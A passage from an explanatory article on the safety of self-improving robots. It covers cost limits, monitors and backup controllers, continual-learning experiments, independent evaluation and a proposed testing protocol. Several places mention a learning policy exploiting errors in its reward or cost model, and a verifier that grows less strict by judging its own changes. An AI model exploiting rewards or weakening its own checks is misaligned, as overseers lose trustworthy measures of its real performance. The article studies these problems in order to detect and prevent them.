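where cₜ is the cost at step t and d is the limit. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of robots that improve themselves, point out that such a limit still permits individual accidents. Suppose breaking a mug costs 1, and the limit is an average of 0.01 per attempt without discounting. A robot that breaks a mug in one attempt out of a hundred meets the limit, but would break four or five mugs in a run as long as FIND's. The limit also protects only against dangers that the cost measures. If a camera-based model estimates the cost, the policy may learn to exploit that model's errors, just as it can exploit a reward.

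A backup controller can take over when a monitor detects danger. This works only if the monitor detects the danger in time, the robot can still recover from its current position, and the backup controller can carry out the recovery. Each policy update can invalidate the monitor, because the changed policy takes the robot into new situations and may represent them differently. If an update leads to physical damage, such as to a joint, restoring an earlier version of the policy won't repair it.

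Zhou and colleagues also warn that a safeguard can hide a policy's faults. If a filter blocks a dangerous movement in every attempt, the robot may have a perfect record while its policy remains unsafe. Developers therefore need to record both the action the policy proposed and the one the robot carried out. A policy that learned with a filter may also need it permanently.

When a person is responsible for emergency stops, they have to be watching the right robot and react quickly enough. An operator supervising one robot arm may manage this, but one supervising several robots may be resetting one while another is about to hit something. The stop signal also has to reach the robot, and the motors have to respond. Training data should distinguish emergency stops from normal endings, or the policy may learn from an interrupted attempt as if it had finished.

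Small risks add up over repeated rounds of learning. If Vₖ is a safety violation in round k and its probability is at most δₖ, the chance of at least one violation in K rounds is at most

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K

A 1% limit on the risk per round guarantees only that the risk over 20 rounds is at most 20%. This bound holds only if each round's estimate remains valid after the policy changes. Resets, recoveries and attempts with rejected updates also count toward this risk, because the robot can cause damage during any of them.

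### Remembering a task without remembering its limits

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) used simulations to test whether a robot that remembers its old tasks also remembers how to do them safely. In one experiment, an arm learned to close a tap, press a button and close a drawer, then went through all three tasks again. A coffee mug stood in the way, and the experiment measured how unsafe the arm's behavior was at each moment by the mug's tilt in degrees.

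To reduce forgetting, they used elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a penalty to the training loss:

(λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is one of the policy's parameters, θᵢ* is its value after an earlier task, and Fᵢ measures how strongly the policy's choices on that task depended on θᵢ. The penalty discourages changes to the parameters that mattered most. The table gives averages for five training runs. A forgetting score near zero means the robot did about as well when it returned to a task as when it last left it.

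| Method | Success | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, with no safety measure | 89% | 0.44 | 112,000 |
| PPO with EWC | 88% | 0.37 | 130,000 |
| CPO, which limits expected cost in each update | 85% | 0.56 | 69,000 |
| PPO with EWC and a cost penalty in the reward | 14% | 0.07 | 25,000 |
| CPPO-PID, which adjusts the cost penalty during training | 1% | −0.62 | 18,000 |

EWC reduced forgetting but did not make the arm safer. The arm's cost rose, which could easily be chance because costs varied enormously between runs, but there is no sign of a decrease. The same happened with a simulated four-legged robot that had to obey a speed limit while it lost and regained legs. EWC lowered its forgetting score from 0.022 to 0.008, but its total cost rose from about 9,200 to 11,100.

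A likely reason is that EWC preserves whatever the policy learned, including dangerous behaviour. Coursey and colleagues tried protecting parameters associated with high-cost behaviour less, but this did not reliably reduce violations either. Penalising costs in the reward did reduce them, although the arm then completed only 14% of its tasks. The last row shows why developers should never report safety without task success, since an arm that completes few tasks has fewer chances to violate a safety constraint.

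Violations also tended to increase when the task changed, even though the rule stayed the same. CPO's violations jumped when the arm first switched from the tap to the button, and again when it returned to the button later. A deployed robot may therefore need the closest supervision just after its task or surroundings change, and an average over a whole training run could hide these jumps. The experiments gave the learning methods a clear signal when the task changed, which a robot in a home would often lack.

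*SafeAdapt* (2026) offers a stronger guarantee. It finds a range of policy parameters that provably preserves safe behaviour on an earlier task, and allows updates only within that range. The proof has to cover every safety-critical situation, so the method currently works only when there are finitely many possible situations and actions. This excludes a physical arm, which moves continuously.

### An evaluator that the robot can't influence

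Zhou and colleagues distinguish between an internal verifier and an independent evaluator. The verifier is part of the learning system and decides which changes to keep after each round. The evaluator consists of test tasks and a scoring rule that the system can't read, train on or change. Both are necessary because the verifier may itself change during learning. If it judged its own changes, it could become less strict without the robot getting better, as happened with the soup detector that trained on its own verdicts.

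In FIND, GPT-5.6 Terra's verdicts train the policy and influence the choice of tasks, so they are part of the learning system. The human test results are independent because Fang and colleagues didn't use those attempts to train the policy or choose tasks. A measurement isn't independent just because people did the judging. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the operators' labels trained the policy, so measuring the result required separate test attempts.

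Independent measurement takes a lot of work. Each evaluation of one FIND policy required people to judge 160 attempts, more than a third as many as the robot made in its six-hour practice run. Finding out whether practice had worked therefore took much of the labelling effort that the automatic judge had saved.

Developers can also weaken an evaluation by using it too often. Suppose they save 20 versions of a policy, all with a true success rate of 70%, and test each one 20 times. The top-scoring version will score about 88% on average, by luck. If they choose that version, they need new test attempts to measure its success rate. The same problem arises when they use test results to adjust the reward or the training settings, even if the robot never has access to the results.

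The test tasks will eventually need to change as the robot takes on new work. Zhou and colleagues recommend retesting earlier versions on the new tasks or keeping a fixed group of tasks for comparison. They also treat keeping an update and using it on a physical robot as separate decisions. A higher success rate may justify keeping an update, but using it on a robot requires evidence that the policy, sensors, monitor and backup controller work safely together.

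### What to measure

The failures described so far suggest a short protocol for testing a robot that learns from its own rewards:

1. **Compare estimated rewards with true outcomes on the same attempts.** Do this before training and after each round, with human judges who don't know the estimates. Count false successes and false failures separately, because they can cancel out in an average. If the estimates increasingly exceed the true outcomes, the policy may be exploiting its reward.
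2. **Count each type of failure.** A success rate alone would have hidden the increase in wrong-drawer failures in Luo and colleagues' hardware test. Record damage and near misses as well, including those in successful attempts.
3. **Repeat old tasks under old and new conditions.** Test immediately after an update as well as at the end of training. Report each task separately so that gains on one don't hide losses on another.
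4. **Record all human help.** Count resets, corrections and emergency stops during practice and testing, and don't credit the policy with a success if a person rescued the attempt.
5. **Repeat the whole training run.** Start several runs from the same policy with different random seeds, and include a comparison run that uses true rewards where possible. More test attempts with one trained policy can't show how much the results vary between runs.

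The number of test attempts needed depends on which failures matter. With 120 attempts, a measured success rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large improvement. Rare accidents require many more attempts. If none occur in 120 independent attempts, the true accident rate could still be as high as 2.5%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without an accident, or about 40 hours of testing for a single version of the policy at FIND's pace of 76 attempts an hour.

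### The case for practising in simulation

*The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (Vedder, 2026) argues that robots should do their reinforcement learning in simulators. Vedder expects robot learning to develop as language models did, with large-scale imitation followed by reinforcement learning in simulated environments. Imitation alone leaves robots unreliable, and he considers it unrealistic for people to correct a model on every new task. He is highly confident in real-to-sim-to-real, in which developers copy real scenes into a traditional simulator, train the policy there and transfer it to the physical robot.

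Simulation would remove many of the difficulties of practice on hardware. The simulator can reset a scene, supply the true outcome and let the robot make mistakes that would be dangerous on hardware. Simulation also makes Luo and colleagues' repair to Robometer possible. According to *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized* (2021), simulated experiments are also easier to reproduce, and developers don't have to maintain thousands of robots that wear out at different rates. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) adds that failures on hardware are slow to find and costly to recover from, but the company has a commercial interest in simulation because it acquired a robot-simulation business in July 2026.

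The main objection to training in simulation is that simulators don't reproduce reality well enough for every task. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, describes a robot from the company Figure that learned to walk in simulation and then walked in reality without adjustments, but he adds that the approach works less well for many other tasks. Cloth, liquids and flexible flower stems are harder to simulate than rigid blocks, and the two fleets improved at tasks involving each of these by practising on physical robots.

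These results show that reinforcement learning and related methods can make physical robots more reliable within hours, without a simulator. *Learning from Fleet Experience* partly answers Vedder's point about corrections, because its robots needed none during the final stage of practice. But people still corrected the robots on each task beforehand and then labelled every attempt. Neither fleet study compared its method with simulated training at the same cost, so Vedder could still be right about which approach will work best on a large scale.

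Training in simulation doesn't make the choice of reward less important. Luo and colleagues' policies learned the wrong-drawer habit in simulation and repeated it on a real cabinet. A simulator's success check can also be wrong, as it was for the book on the shelf.

Developers can combine the two approaches by training first on true outcomes in simulation, then using physical practice to correct what the simulator gets wrong. In a home that nobody has copied into a simulator, the robot would still have to learn from its own estimates or from the people who live there.
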